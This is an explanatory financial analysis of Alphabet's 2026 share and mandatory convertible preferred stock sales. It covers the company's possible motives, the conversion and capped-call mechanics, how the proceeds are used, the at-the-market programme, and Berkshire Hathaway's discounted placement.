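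A one-step downgrade would also have cost Alphabet little. In February, Oracle, which S&P then rated seven steps lower, paid spreads about 0.7 to 1 percentage points wider than Alphabet's. That averages 0.10 to 0.14 points per step, or $50–70 million a year on $50 billion of new bonds. A downgrade could still worry Alphabet because its cloud customers and partners rely on its guarantees. The rating probably mattered to Alphabet's plan for several years of heavy spending, but it can't explain why the company needed to sell shares in June.

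### A bond market full of hyperscaler debt

Alphabet might have found it harder to sell another $50 billion of bonds than its credit rating suggests, because many funds limit how much they lend to one company or industry. According to Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026), hyperscalers, data center companies and chipmakers had already sold about $165 billion of bonds before mid-2026, $27 billion more than in all of 2025. The same paper puts technology at about 10% of a leading index of US corporate bonds.

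The speed of borrowing may matter more than the total. Mawer warned that several bond sales of $30–60 billion within a few weeks could push up yields. A single $50 billion bond sale would have been far larger than Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025, which Mawer called the largest that did not fund an acquisition.

Lenders may demand higher yields when they expect a company to keep borrowing, and selling shares can reassure them that they won't have to finance everything. After Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, for example, their spreads widened by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. In early 2026, Oracle announced that it would raise about half of that year's money from shares and the rest in a single bond sale. Spreads on its existing bonds then narrowed by about 0.3 points, even though it was about to sell more, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears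 the supply cloud with record demand* (2026).

But investors were still eager to lend in June. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds that month and received nearly $89 billion of orders, although its credit rating was much lower than Alphabet's. Neuberger Berman noted that before the borrowing boom, the five hyperscalers made up close to 20% of the value of the world's stock markets but only about 3.5% of investment-grade debt. That suggests bond investors had room to own more.

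Alphabet could also have spread its bond sales over several months and several currencies, as it had been doing. If selling more bonds had raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, it would have paid an extra $125 million a year on $50 billion of debt.

The stock market was getting crowded with new AI shares too. In *AI's mega stock deals raise specter of more shares than buyers*, Wittenstein and Ren (2026) reported doubts that investors could absorb them all. Crowding gave Alphabet a reason to raise money in both markets, which fits what it said about balance, but it is a weak reason to avoid bonds altogether in June.

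### Selling while the share price was high

The higher a company's share price, the fewer shares it has to sell to raise a given amount. The announcement pushed Alphabet's stock down about 4%, but it was still up 17% for the year, according to California Insider's *Alphabet Plans to Raise $80 Billion in Stock Sale*. The newsletter writer saanyaojha asked in *Google Cuts The Line* why Alphabet would use debt when public markets seemed so willing to provide "cheap capital" for AI.

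Alphabet's earlier behavior partly fits this explanation. Altimetry calculates that the company spent almost $350 billion buying back its own shares over the previous decade. Alphabet stopped the buybacks in 2026 and then sold new shares, but it may have stopped only because it needed the cash for data centers.

A high price helps existing shareholders only if it is more than the shares are worth. Myers and Majluf described investors' suspicion that companies sell shares when managers think they are overpriced. Outsiders can't tell whether that was true here, because they don't know what Alphabet's managers thought. Morningstar's estimate of $433 a share, 22% above the offering price, suggests the shares were underpriced. Morningstar also took some reassurance from Berkshire's willingness to buy at around $350. Neither is strong evidence, because both firms can misjudge a company. If Alphabet's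 managers agreed with Morningstar's estimate, they gave up several billion dollars of value to keep their borrowing capacity, and the price would be a reason against the sale.

### Servers that may lose their value

Alphabet doesn't know how much money its new data centers will earn. Most of its infrastructure spending goes to servers, which better chips can make obsolete within a few years. Alphabet would have to repay debt even if demand for AI fell, whereas new shareholders would bear part of the loss.

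Myers argued in 1977 that a company with heavy debt may turn down a good investment because much of the benefit would go to its existing lenders, whose loans would become safer. Companies whose value depends on future investments should therefore borrow less. This argument fits AI companies well, but Alphabet had so little debt that it was unlikely to face the problem.

Alphabet's lenders also have a claim on the whole company rather than on particular servers, so profits from Search and YouTube could cover the interest even if a data center failed. Alphabet can issue bonds that fall due in three or five years to match the life of its chips. The buildings and power connections last much longer, and California Insider quotes an emailed comment that long-term AI bonds reflect the "multi-decade useful life of data centers". This explanation is therefore a better argument against taking on very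 high debt than against borrowing another $50 billion, and Alphabet's executives did not offer it in June.

### Getting ahead of SpaceX and Anthropic

Alphabet announced its share sale shortly before SpaceX was due to raise $75 billion in its initial public offering. An article on Ubirata Online suggested that Alphabet wanted to raise the money before investors committed theirs to SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Saanyaojha made the same argument, calling it a "scheduling advantage" to go first when money for AI is limited.

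The timing is only circumstantial evidence for this. On the day Alphabet announced its sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had confidentially filed for an IPO, according to *Alphabet plans $80 billion stock sale as AI spending surges* (Oelofse, 2026). Alphabet could hardly have arranged a sale this large within hours in response, although as an investor in Anthropic it may have already known about the plans. Alphabet also had little reason to want Anthropic's IPO to go badly, because its own stake would lose value.

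The approaching IPOs can help explain why Alphabet sold shares at the start of June rather than in July or August, but not why it chose shares over bonds. If Alphabet feared a shortage of buyers for AI stocks, it could have borrowed instead of competing with SpaceX for them.

### Spending more than the forecast

Several analysts inferred that Alphabet was preparing to spend more than it had told investors. Barton Crockett of the investment bank Rosenblatt wrote that the sale suggested higher capital spending in 2027 than analysts expected, and negative free cash flow. Morningstar called the sale a "clear signal" that Alphabet planned to invest substantially more. In *Alphabet's $80 billion equity raise*, Crowther also saw it as a sign that AI spending could keep rising.

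Later events supported them. In July, Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast and reported negative free cash flow, and its stock dipped (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). In May, IESE Insight (2026) had still described the margin between Alphabet's cash flow and its capex as "narrow but positive".

The outlook for the following years worsened too. The S&P report from before the sale forecast that the hyperscalers' cash flow would start recovering in 2027 or 2028. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) predicted negative free cash flow at Alphabet and five other companies in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

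This does not prove that Alphabet had already decided on the higher spending when it sold the shares. It may have raised the forecast because demand grew in June and July, or because the share sale had given it the money. It had already told investors in April that capex would rise significantly in 2027.

Higher spending explains why Alphabet needed more money, and it also gives the company a reason to save its borrowing capacity. Myers and Majluf argued that companies should build up "financial slack", meaning cash and unused capacity to borrow, so that they never have to sell shares at a bad time to pay for a good project. Companies can build slack by selling shares when managers know little that investors don't. Alphabet had published its quarterly results about a month before the sale, which narrowed the gap between what managers and investors knew. But it had still not told investors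 how much it planned to spend in 2027.

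## How does the mandatory convertible preferred stock work?

Alphabet sold the mandatory convertible preferred stock, about $19 billion of the June total, in two series. Series A turns into Class A shares and trades on Nasdaq as GOOGM. Series B turns into Class C shares and trades as GOOGN. Their terms are nearly identical, so Series A shows how both work.

Each $50 depositary share is one twentieth of a $1,000 preferred share and pays 6.25% a year, or about $3.13. Around May 15, 2029, it automatically converts into Class A shares, whatever they are worth, so Alphabet never has to repay the $50 in cash. Investors in an ordinary convertible bond can choose repayment if the share price has fallen.

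### How many shares investors will receive

The number of Class A shares depends on their average price over 20 trading days, from about mid-April to mid-May 2029. Alphabet's prospectus for Series A sets an upper and a lower limit. Each $1,000 preferred share converts into at most 2.8160 Class A shares and at least 2.2520. Dividing $1,000 by each limit gives the two share prices at which the conversion rule changes:

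- $1,000 ÷ 2.8160 = $355.11
- $1,000 ÷ 2.2520 = $444.05

The lower price is almost exactly what investors paid for a Class A share in the June offering, and the upper price is 25% higher. For one depositary share, the rule works as follows:

- If the average price is below $355.11, the investor receives 0.1408 Class A shares. That is how many $50 would have bought in June, so the investor bears the full fall in the share price.
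- If the average price is between $355.11 and $444.05, the investor receives $50 worth of shares. At $400, for example, that is 0.125 of a share. The investor gains nothing from a rise within this range, because Alphabet hands over fewer shares as the price goes up.
- If the average price is above $444.05, the investor receives 0.1126 shares. These are worth more than $50, but only 80% as much as the shares that $50 would have bought in June.

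Using a 20-day average reduces the effect of one unusual day on the outcome. It also means the shares may be worth slightly more or less on the day investors receive them than the formula implies.

Alphabet will adjust the conversion rates for certain events, such as a stock split. The rates generally don't change when the company sells more ordinary shares for cash, as it can under the ATM programme.

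### Comparison with ordinary shares

The preferred stock pays much higher dividends than ordinary shares. One depositary share should pay about $9.20 in dividends by May 2029. Class A shares pay 22 cents a quarter, according to Google Finance's *Alphabet Inc Class A* (2026). At that rate, $50 of Class A shares bought at the offering price would pay about $0.35 over the same period.

| Class A price in spring 2029 | Depositary share at conversion | Depositary share plus dividends | $50 of Class A shares plus dividends |
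|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $42.24 | $51.44 | $42.58 |
| $400 | $50.00 | $59.20 | $56.66 |
| $500 | $56.30 | $65.50 | $70.73 |
| $600 | $67.56 | $76.76 | $84.81 |

The preferred stock does better than ordinary shares unless the share price ends above about $418, which is 18% more than the offering price. With dividends included, preferred investors get their $50 back as long as Class A shares end above about $290, though at that price they make no profit over the three years.

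The preferred stock pays a 6.25% dividend, more than the around 5% at which Alphabet could borrow, to compensate investors for disadvantages that bond investors don't face. A bond investor gets the full amount back at the end, while a preferred investor can lose money if the shares fall. Preferred investors also give up the first 25% of any rise in the share price and a fifth of the value above that. The dividend is therefore not comparable with the interest rate on a bond.

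### Dividends in cash or shares

Alphabet pays the dividend in February, May, August and November. The first payment, in August 2026, was due to be about $0.61 per depositary share because it covered only the time since June 5. Each later payment is about $0.78. If Alphabet pays every dividend on both series in cash, the total will be about $3.5 billion by May 2029.

Alphabet can also pay some or all of a dividend in new Class A shares. It values those shares at 97% of their average price over five trading days, so investors receive slightly more than they would in cash. For example, a $0.78 dividend would become shares worth about $0.81 at that average price. Paying in shares would save Alphabet cash but increase the number of shares.

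When Alphabet pays a dividend in shares, it cannot issue more than it would need at a share price of $124.29, about 35% of the offering price. This limit would matter only if the price collapsed. If the shares it issues are worth less than the dividend, Alphabet must pay the difference in cash, if the law allows.

Alphabet's board must approve each dividend and could decide not to. Missed dividends add up without interest, and Alphabet generally cannot pay dividends on its ordinary shares or buy them back until it has paid the missed ones. The preferred investors have almost no voting rights, but they can elect two additional directors if Alphabet misses six quarterly payments. Alphabet would pay any dividends still owed at conversion in extra shares, with cash making up any shortfall.

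If Alphabet went bankrupt before the conversion date, preferred investors would rank behind its lenders but ahead of ordinary shareholders. They would have a claim to $50 per depositary share plus unpaid dividends. After conversion, they would have the same rights as any other Class A shareholder.

### Converting early

Investors can convert at any time before May 15, 2029, but only in groups of 20 depositary shares, which together make up one preferred share. For each group, they receive the minimum of 2.2520 Class A shares, whatever the stock price.

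Converting early is usually a bad deal. If Class A shares were trading at $355, an investor who converted early would get $800 worth of shares for a $1,000 investment and lose the remaining dividends. Even at $500, where the minimum rate would apply anyway, the investor would be trading dividends of $62.50 a year for about $2 a year. Investors who want to exit can normally sell their depositary shares on Nasdaq instead.

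If another company takes over Alphabet or its Class A shares leave the major US stock exchanges, investors have at least 20 days to convert at a special rate, unless the May 2029 deadline comes first. They also receive the present value of their remaining dividends. In a takeover at $400 a share in May 2027, each preferred share would convert into 2.3920 Class A shares. That is more than the minimum but less than the 2.5 shares it would convert into at the same price in 2029. A takeover is unlikely because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about 53% of the votes.

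Alphabet has no right to force investors to sell their depositary shares back early, so it can only buy from those willing to sell.

### How Series B differs

Series B has the same $50 price, 6.25% dividend and conversion date, but converts into Class C shares. Each $1,000 preferred share converts into 2.2740 to 2.8420 Class C shares, according to Alphabet's prospectus for this series. The two threshold prices are therefore about $351.86 and $439.75.

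These numbers differ slightly because Class C shares were about 1% cheaper than Class A shares in the June offering. In both series, the lower threshold is close to the offering price and the upper one is 25% higher. The limit on dividends paid in shares also differs slightly, at $123.15. For most investors, the main difference is that Series A holders eventually get voting rights.

### Why Alphabet might prefer it to ordinary shares

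Credit rating agencies usually count mandatory convertible stock mostly or entirely as equity, because the company doesn't have to repay it and the investors will soon become ordinary shareholders. This treatment helped Oracle when it sold similar stock.

It probably mattered less to Alphabet. Even if S&P had counted all $19.25 billion of the preferred stock as debt, that would have been only about a tenth of the debt Alphabet could have added before risking a downgrade.

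The structure also lets Alphabet issue fewer shares if its stock does well. If the price rises by at least 25%, Alphabet will issue 20% fewer shares than if it had raised the same amount by selling ordinary shares in June. If the price falls, Alphabet will issue about the same number as in an ordinary sale but will also have paid the higher dividends.

The structure should therefore appeal more to managers who expect the share price to rise. Alphabet's use of it is weak evidence that its managers were optimistic, because they sold a similar amount of ordinary shares at the same time.

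Preferred stock can also attract investors who would not have bought ordinary shares. Alphabet's ordinary dividend is about 0.26% of its share price, too low for many income funds. The London Company, an investment firm, bought the 6.25% preferred stock for its income strategy. Insider Monkey's *Alphabet (GOOGL)*, an article about the firm's third-quarter letter to investors, describes the attraction as "Yield and Equity Upside".

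Alphabet also expected many buyers to use a strategy called convertible arbitrage. A hedge fund buys the preferred stock and sells short the ordinary shares, meaning it borrows and sells them and must return them later. If the share price falls, the fund loses money on the preferred stock but can buy back the borrowed shares for less.

For example, a fund might buy 1,000 depositary shares for $50,000 and sell short 100 Class A shares. Each year it would collect $3,125 in preferred dividends and pay the lender of the shares $88 in ordinary dividends, plus a borrowing fee. The preferred stock does not move exactly in line with the ordinary shares, so the fund has to keep adjusting the number it has sold short. If it does this well, it can earn a return without betting much on whether Alphabet's stock goes up or down.

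### The capped call

If Alphabet's share price is above $444.05, the company has to give preferred investors shares worth more than the $1,000 they paid. It bought capped calls to recover some of this cost. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, called the strike price. If the market price is higher, the owner gains the difference. A capped call is cheaper because this gain stops growing once the share price reaches a second, higher level.

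Alphabet bought the capped calls from one or more financial institutions, which could include the banks that sold the preferred stock. For Series A, the strike price is $444.05, the same as the upper conversion threshold, and the cap is $532.67, 50% above the June offering price. For Series B, the cap is $527.80.

The capped calls cost $439.7 million for each series, or $52.50 per preferred share, before the underwriters used their over-allotment options. Covering the additional preferred stock brought the total for both series to about $1.0 billion.

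Suppose Class A shares average $500 in spring 2029. Each preferred share converts into 2.2520 Class A shares, worth $1,126. The share price is $55.95 above the capped call's strike price, so the call pays Alphabet $55.95 for each of those 2.2520 shares, or $126 in total. Alphabet normally receives this in its own shares, which at $500 comes to 0.2520 of a share. Alphabet's share count therefore rises by a net two shares, worth $1,000.

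| Class A price | Shares given to investors | Shares received from capped call | Net new shares | Value of net new shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 2.5000 | 0 | 2.5000 | $1,000 |
| $444.05 | 2.2520 | 0 | 2.2520 | $1,000 |
| $500 | 2.2520 | 0.2520 | 2.0000 | $1,000 |
| $532.67 | 2.2520 | 0.3747 | 1.8773 | $1,000 |
| $600 | 2.2520 | 0.3326 | 1.9194 | $1,152 |

With the capped call, Alphabet gives up a net $1,000 worth of shares at any stock price from $355 to $533, instead of $355 to $444. This doesn't affect preferred investors, because the capped call is a separate contract between Alphabet and the banks. If the stock is at $500, they still receive 2.2520 shares.

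When the share price is above $532.67, the capped call pays no more than about $200 per preferred share, and Alphabet bears the cost of any further rise. That payment buys back fewer shares as the price climbs, so the net number of new shares starts to increase again.

If the share price ends at or below $444.05, the capped call pays nothing and Alphabet loses what it spent. Alphabet breaks even at about $467. At the cap, the contracts for both series would pay about $3.8 billion, nearly four times what they cost.

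Alphabet warned in its pricing announcement that the banks' trading could affect its share price. Banks that sell options usually protect themselves by trading the shares or related derivatives, and they adjust these positions as the price changes. They are likely to do so during the 20 days that determine the conversion rate. Alphabet also has no collateral from the banks, so it might not receive what it was owed if one failed. The potential loss would be largest when Alphabet's stock had risen most.

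The preferred stock and capped calls together will save Alphabet money, compared with selling ordinary shares, only if its share price rises substantially. Class A shares would have to end above about $437, assuming Alphabet could have sold more ordinary shares at the June price and ignoring when the payments fall due. If they end below $355, the arrangement will have cost roughly $4.4 billion more than selling ordinary shares, mostly because of the dividends. If they end at the capped calls' cap, it will have saved about $5.2 billion.

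### Trading since June

The depositary shares (GOOGM) stayed close to $50 for most of the summer, then fell sharply in October. They ended June at $50.82 and September at $49.09, according to the broker Upstox's *Alphabet Share Price* page (2026). They dropped to $41.28 by the end of October and $39.62 on November 20, about 21% below the issue price.

GOOGN followed a similar path. It traded at $51.08 on June 18, according to Stock Analysis' *Alphabet Inc. (GOOG.N)* (2026). Syfe's *Trade GOOGN anytime, even after market hours* shows that it had fallen to $48.66 by August 28. GOOGM was at $48.95 that day.

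These prices come from brokers and a data website rather than Nasdaq's records, and the sources differ slightly on GOOGM's highest price. Quoted dividend yields can also be misleading. In August, Syfe listed about 1.3% for both series, which appears to count only the short first payment. A full year's dividends would have been about 6.4% of the price.

On September 24, Class A shares closed at $342.36, about 4% below the offering price. At that price, the shares underlying one GOOGM depositary share were worth $48.20, close to GOOGM's price at the end of the month. The later drop in GOOGM's price would be hard to explain without a large fall in Alphabet's ordinary shares. GOOGM began trading without its November dividend on October 30, but that accounts for only about $0.78 of the decline.

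Investors who bought GOOGM at $50 and still held it on November 20 had lost about 18%, after counting the first two dividends. Someone who bought at $39.62 that day could expect another $7.81 in dividends before conversion, and would break even if Class A shares averaged about $226 in spring 2029.

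## How much of the money goes to AI data centers?

Alphabet did not reserve a fixed part of the raise for AI. It assigned about $30 billion of the $90 billion to tax bills on the shares it gives employees. Its stated plans left about $58.5 billion, or 65% of the total, that it could spend on data centers or other things.

The idea that the whole sum was for AI came from Alphabet. The title of its June 1 press release describes an $80 billion raise "to Expand AI Infrastructure and Compute" (Alphabet, 2026). The text is less specific and says the underwritten sales and the Berkshire placement were for "general corporate purposes, including capital expenditures to scale AI infrastructure and global compute".

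"General corporate purposes" is standard wording in securities sales, and it covers almost anything a company normally pays for, such as servers, acquisitions, debt repayments or fines. Alphabet used the same phrase for the bonds it sold in the first half of 2026. The mention of AI indicates the main intended use of the money, but it doesn't commit Alphabet to spending any particular amount on it.

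The table divides the full $90 billion by stated purpose. It assumes Alphabet eventually sells all $40 billion of shares under the ATM programme, and it does not deduct commissions on those sales.

| Stated purpose | $ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| General corporate purposes, including AI infrastructure (June sales) | 48.5 | 54% |
| Taxes on employees' shares in 2026 (ATM programme) | 30.0 | 33% |
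| General corporate purposes (rest of the ATM programme) | 10.0 | 11% |
| Capped calls | 1.0 | 1% |
| Banks' fees and other expenses of the June sales | 0.5 | 1% |
| **Total** | **90.0** | **100%** |

### Why employees' taxes require new shares

Alphabet pays many of its employees partly in restricted stock units. Each unit is a promise to deliver one share on a set date if the employee still works there. On that date the unit "vests", and the employee owes income tax on the share's value, just as they would on salary.

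Suppose 100 units vest when the share price is $350. The employee has earned $35,000 and owes, say, 40% of it in tax, or $14,000. Alphabet withholds 40 shares, gives the employee the other 60 and pays the $14,000 tax from its own cash. It never issues the 40 shares, so it has in effect bought them from the employee at the market price.

Alphabet worked this way before the raise and still does, but it now plans to recover the cash by selling new shares on the stock exchange. In the example, it would sell 40 new shares at $350 each to get its $14,000 back.

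Other companies often use a method called "sell to cover". The company issues all 100 shares, and a broker sells 40 of them on the employee's behalf and uses the money to pay the tax. Alphabet said its new approach would "mimic" this method, and the results are the same if the share price doesn't move:

| Method | Shares the employee keeps | New shares issued | Change in the company's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
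| Alphabet's old method | 60 | 60 | −$14,000 |
| Sell to cover | 60 | 100 | none |
| Alphabet's new method | 60 | 100 | none |

The employee ends up with 60 shares in every case, which is why Alphabet could call this an "administrative change", but for other shareholders it is a financing decision. If the company in the example started with 10,000 shares, someone with 100 of them would own 0.994% of it under the old method and 0.990% under the new one, but the company would have $14,000 more in cash. As long as Alphabet sells the new shares for what they are worth, the other shareholders are neither richer nor poorer.

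The old method worked like a small, continuous share buyback. In the first half of 2026, 86 million units vested and Alphabet issued about 55 million shares to employees, according to figures in its second-quarter report, so it kept back a little over a third of the shares. Its payments for share awards, which are mostly these taxes, came to $12.1 billion. Alphabet had stopped its ordinary buybacks by then, but it was still spending about $2 billion a month in a way that held down the number of shares, and the ATM programme lets it stop that too.

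In sell to cover, a broker normally sells an employee's shares within a day or so of vesting, but under the new method Alphabet can wait weeks or months. If Alphabet pays $14,000 in tax when the share price is $350 and the price then falls to $280, it has to sell 50 shares instead of 40 to recover the money. If the price rises, it can sell fewer. The company and its other shareholders bear this risk, not the employee.

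Alphabet expected to use about $30 billion from the ATM programme for taxes due on vesting stock units in calendar year 2026. If it kept paying at the rate of the first half, the bill for the year would be about $24 billion, leaving about $6 billion more for general corporate purposes, including data centers. The $30 billion estimate may allow for a higher share price, which increases the tax on each unit, or for more units vesting later in the year.

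The $30 billion probably also includes taxes that Alphabet had already paid. The company did not plan to sell any shares under the programme before July, and by then it had paid the $12.1 billion due for the first half. If the $30 billion is meant to cover the whole year's taxes, part of it would replace cash that Alphabet had already spent.

Alphabet said it would use the new method "for a period of time" but gave no end date. If Alphabet continues using it into 2027, the $10 billion left in the programme would cover less than half of another year's taxes at the 2026 rate. Alphabet would then need permission to sell more shares, or would have to pay the taxes from its own cash again.

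### Does the tax money pay for servers anyway?

Money is interchangeable, so it may not matter much which bill Alphabet pays with the proceeds. Under the old method, Alphabet paid the taxes from the same savings that paid for servers. If it recovers $30 billion by selling shares, it has $30 billion more to spend on data centers. By this reasoning, all of the $90 billion could pay for AI except the $1.5 billion spent on fees and capped calls.

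This is correct about the cash, but the same $30 billion also makes it easier for Alphabet to pay dividends or buy another company. If money is interchangeable, nobody can trace either the tax money or the money raised in June to servers.

How Alphabet used all of its cash is a better guide. The table is based on the company's cash flow statement for the first half of 2026, when it brought in $189.2 billion from its operations, share sales, borrowing (after repayments) and sales of stakes in its subsidiaries.

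| Use of cash, January–June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 80.6 |
| Acquisitions | 33.7 |
| Stakes in private companies, after sales | 20.4 |
| Payments for employee share awards | 12.1 |
| Dividends | 5.2 |
| Other | 2.2 |
| Added to cash and securities | 35.0 |
| **Total** | **189.2** |

Capital expenditure made up 43% of the money Alphabet paid out. At that share, about $21 billion of the $49.6 billion raised from shares and preferred stock would have gone to capital expenditure. But much of the $49.6 billion was probably still unspent at the end of June, because it had arrived less than four weeks earlier.

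Capex is also an imperfect measure of spending on AI data centers. It includes offices and servers that run Search and YouTube, but leaves out some spending on AI. The stakes in private companies, for example, probably include a large payment to Anthropic, because only $20 billion of the $40 billion that Alphabet committed in March was left by the end of June. Alphabet's inventory also grew from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in six months, probably in large part because it had begun selling its AI chips for use in other companies' data centers.

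Another approach is to assume that Alphabet spends its operating cash flow on capex first and uses outside money only for the rest. Capex exceeded operating cash flow by $5.9 billion in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026), and by $9.1 billion in the third. Alphabet therefore needed about $15 billion of outside money for data centers from April through September, much less than the $49.5 billion it received in June.

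Rijo calculates that Alphabet had to spend another $63–73 billion between October and December to meet its capex forecast for the year. If operating cash flow stayed at the third-quarter level of $42.3 billion, it would fall $21–31 billion short of that spending, bringing the total gap since April to $36–46 billion. The June sales left $48.5 billion after costs. By this measure, most of that money would have gone to capex by the end of the year, and Alphabet would not have needed the tax money for capex.

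Even the shortfall isn't entirely due to data centers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software. If Alphabet paid it in the third quarter and, as is usual, counted it under operating cash flow, the fine accounts for more than half of that quarter's $9.1 billion shortfall. Employee taxes don't add to the shortfall, because Alphabet records them as financing, like the share sales.

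These calculations don't show whether Alphabet built more because of the raise. Before it announced the sale, it planned to spend $180–190 billion in 2026. It increased that forecast by $15 billion in July, and the chief financial officer cited faster delivery of new capacity to meet demand, EconoTimes reported. The sale may have made the increase easier to afford, but it could have added at most $15 billion to the published plan for 2026. The rest of the money replaced other funding, went to other uses or was saved for later years.

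Most of what Alphabet has promised to buy in those years is for AI. Its purchase commitments rose from $332.4 billion in March to $924.4 billion at the end of September, according to Rijo's account of the third-quarter filing. Alphabet's report for the previous quarter described such commitments as mainly for technical infrastructure and inventory. The whole $90 billion would cover about a tenth of the September total. It is reasonable to say the raise helps pay for AI, but "$85 billion for AI data centers" misstates how Alphabet said it would use the money.

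### How an at-the-market sale works

Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley manage the ATM programme, which means they sell shares when Alphabet asks them to.

In a typical ATM sale, the company tells a manager how many shares to sell, over what period and at what minimum price. The manager sells them in small batches during normal trading. Buyers pay the market price and usually can't tell that the shares are new. A day after each trade, the company delivers the shares and receives the money, minus the manager's commission.

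In the June underwritten offering, the banks took the risk of reselling the shares, and Alphabet knew exactly how much it would receive. Under the at-the-market (ATM) programme, the managers normally don't take that risk, and Alphabet gets that day's market price. It can stop selling if the price falls too far, but then it doesn't raise the money. The programme works well for the cash Alphabet needs repeatedly over the year for its employees' taxes, but it would have been a slow way to raise the $50 billion.

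The agreement also lets Alphabet sell shares directly to a manager, which then resells them, or arrange a forward sale, in which it agrees on a price now but delivers the shares and collects the money later. In the meantime, the bank usually borrows shares from other investors and sells those. A forward sale would protect Alphabet if its share price fell before it needed the cash.

Companies usually report ATM sales as quarterly totals and don't announce each one, so investors know that new shares may be reaching the market but not how many on a given day. Alphabet warned in its second-quarter report that even the expectation of such sales could lower its share price.

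### Sales so far

Alphabet made its first sales under the programme after June. The $12.4 billion of new stock that Rijo reported for the third quarter almost certainly came from it, because Alphabet had no other share sale under way. That is an average of about $190 million per trading day, and it leaves about $27.6 billion of the programme unsold.

The average price was probably near $340, a rough estimate from two days of trading. Class C shares closed at $334.98 on September 23, according to Google, and Class A shares at $342.36 the next day. At $340, Alphabet would have sold about 36 million shares. That price is about 4% below what investors paid in the June offering.

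The $12.4 billion is close to the $12.1 billion that Alphabet paid for share awards in the first half of the year. This may be a coincidence, but it would fit a plan to recover the earlier payments first. Alphabet would have to sell another $17.6 billion to reach its $30 billion estimate.

Those sales became more dilutive for existing shareholders in the autumn, when Alphabet's share price fell. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reported that Class A shares closed at $283.82 on October 29, the day after Alphabet published its third-quarter results. At that price, Alphabet would need to issue about 62 million shares to raise $17.6 billion, compared with 52 million at $340.

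The lower price also reduces the amount Alphabet needs, because the tax on newly vesting shares falls with it. In the earlier example, if the 100 units vested at $284 instead of $350, the tax would be $11,360, and Alphabet could still recover it by selling 40 shares. It would need to sell extra shares only to recover taxes it paid when the price was higher. If the share price stays low, the tax bill for 2026 could be well below $30 billion, and Alphabet could sell fewer shares or keep more of the proceeds for other purposes. The next figures are due with its fourth-quarter results in early 2027.

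## Who bought the shares, and at what price?

Berkshire Hathaway was the only buyer Alphabet named when it announced the sale. Berkshire paid $10 billion for 28.6 million new shares, split evenly by value between Class A and Class C, and agreed on the price before the public offering. Public investors paid about 1% more the next day.

### Berkshire's price

Goldman Sachs bankers called Berkshire the weekend before the announcement, and Greg Abel, who had succeeded Warren Buffett as chief executive in January, quickly agreed to join the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Goldman’s Weekend Call to Berkshire Spurs an $80 Billion Deal* (2026).

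Berkshire paid $351.81 for each Class A share and $348.20 for each Class C share. The broker Webull puts the discount at 6.5% and reports that Abel and Buffett discussed it before completing the deal. Alphabet's announcement doesn't explain how the two companies set these prices, but the discount was probably taken from the closing prices on June 1. IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett's Successor Bets £7.4B on Google* gives a closing price of £276.95 that day, or about $372 at the article's exchange rate. Taking 6.5% off that gives roughly Berkshire's Class C price. The same discount implies that Class A closed at about $376.

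Berkshire can't resell these shares as freely as ordinary investors can resell theirs. Alphabet did not register them with the US securities regulator, so Berkshire can sell them in the United States only if Alphabet registers them later or an exemption applies. The usual exemption becomes available after six months, around December 4. Alphabet also gave Berkshire registration rights, which let it have the shares registered for resale.

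Alphabet's share prospectus describes no promise by Berkshire to refrain from selling its shares for a set period (a lock-up). Alphabet's directors and executives agreed to a lock-up, with some exceptions, that lasted until the company published its second-quarter results in July. Alphabet agreed not to sell more shares during the same period, apart from those in the June deals and a few other exceptions.

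### Berkshire's growing stake

Berkshire began building its Alphabet stake in the third quarter of 2025. It bought nearly 40 million shares in the first quarter of 2026 for an estimated $13 billion, according to an article on Longport. This more than tripled its holding, to about 57.8 million shares.

By the end of June, Berkshire owned nearly 106 million shares, according to EconoTimes' *Berkshire Held $37.8 Billion Alphabet Stake at June 30*. The stake was less than 1% of Alphabet, but only Apple and American Express were larger holdings in Berkshire's US stock portfolio.

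*Berkshire pads Delta, Alphabet stakes as Abel taps cash pile* (Rajbhandari, 2026) reports that Berkshire added 48.1 million Alphabet shares in the second quarter. The private placement accounts for 28.6 million, so Berkshire bought about 19.5 million more elsewhere, worth around $7 billion at the end of June. Its filings give only quarter-end holdings, so they don't show whether it bought those shares before the deal, in the public offering or on the stock exchange afterwards.

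Reports in July valued Berkshire's stake at only $31 billion, probably because Berkshire did not disclose the other 19.5 million shares it had bought until August. The $31 billion roughly matches the value of its holding at the end of March plus the placement.

In a CNBC interview in July, Buffett said "I initiated it" about the whole Alphabet position, not specifically the June purchase. He added that Abel "is the decider", according to Quartz (2026). His account is thus compatible with Goldman proposing the June deal and Abel approving it.

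Buffett had avoided most technology companies because he didn't understand them well enough, and he called passing on Google a mistake. According to *Buffett says AI giants are ‘playing a game they don’t want to* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he became interested once Google and its rivals began spending heavily on physical assets, as railroads and utilities do. Berkshire has owned such businesses for decades.

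Buffett's comments show more confidence in Alphabet as a company than in the returns on its data centers. He thought Google was more likely to succeed than most investments Wall Street sells, but said the big technology companies "don't have any choice" about spending so much on AI.

### The public offering

Alphabet priced the public offering on June 2, after investors had a day to react to the announcement. Class A shares closed at $361.85 that day, about 4% below their implied price on June 1. Alphabet then sold 25.5 million shares of each class to the underwriters' clients, before the banks used their over-allotment options.

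| Price per share | Class A | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 close, before the announcement (estimated) | $376 | $372 |
| June 2 close | $361.85 | $358.39 |
| Public offering | $355.20 | $351.80 |
| Berkshire placement | $351.81 | $348.20 |
| Alphabet's proceeds from the public offering, after the banks' fee | $351.74 | $348.38 |

Both classes of shares sold for 1.84% less than their June 2 closing prices. Including the shares sold under the banks' options, investors paid about $388 million less than they would have at those prices.

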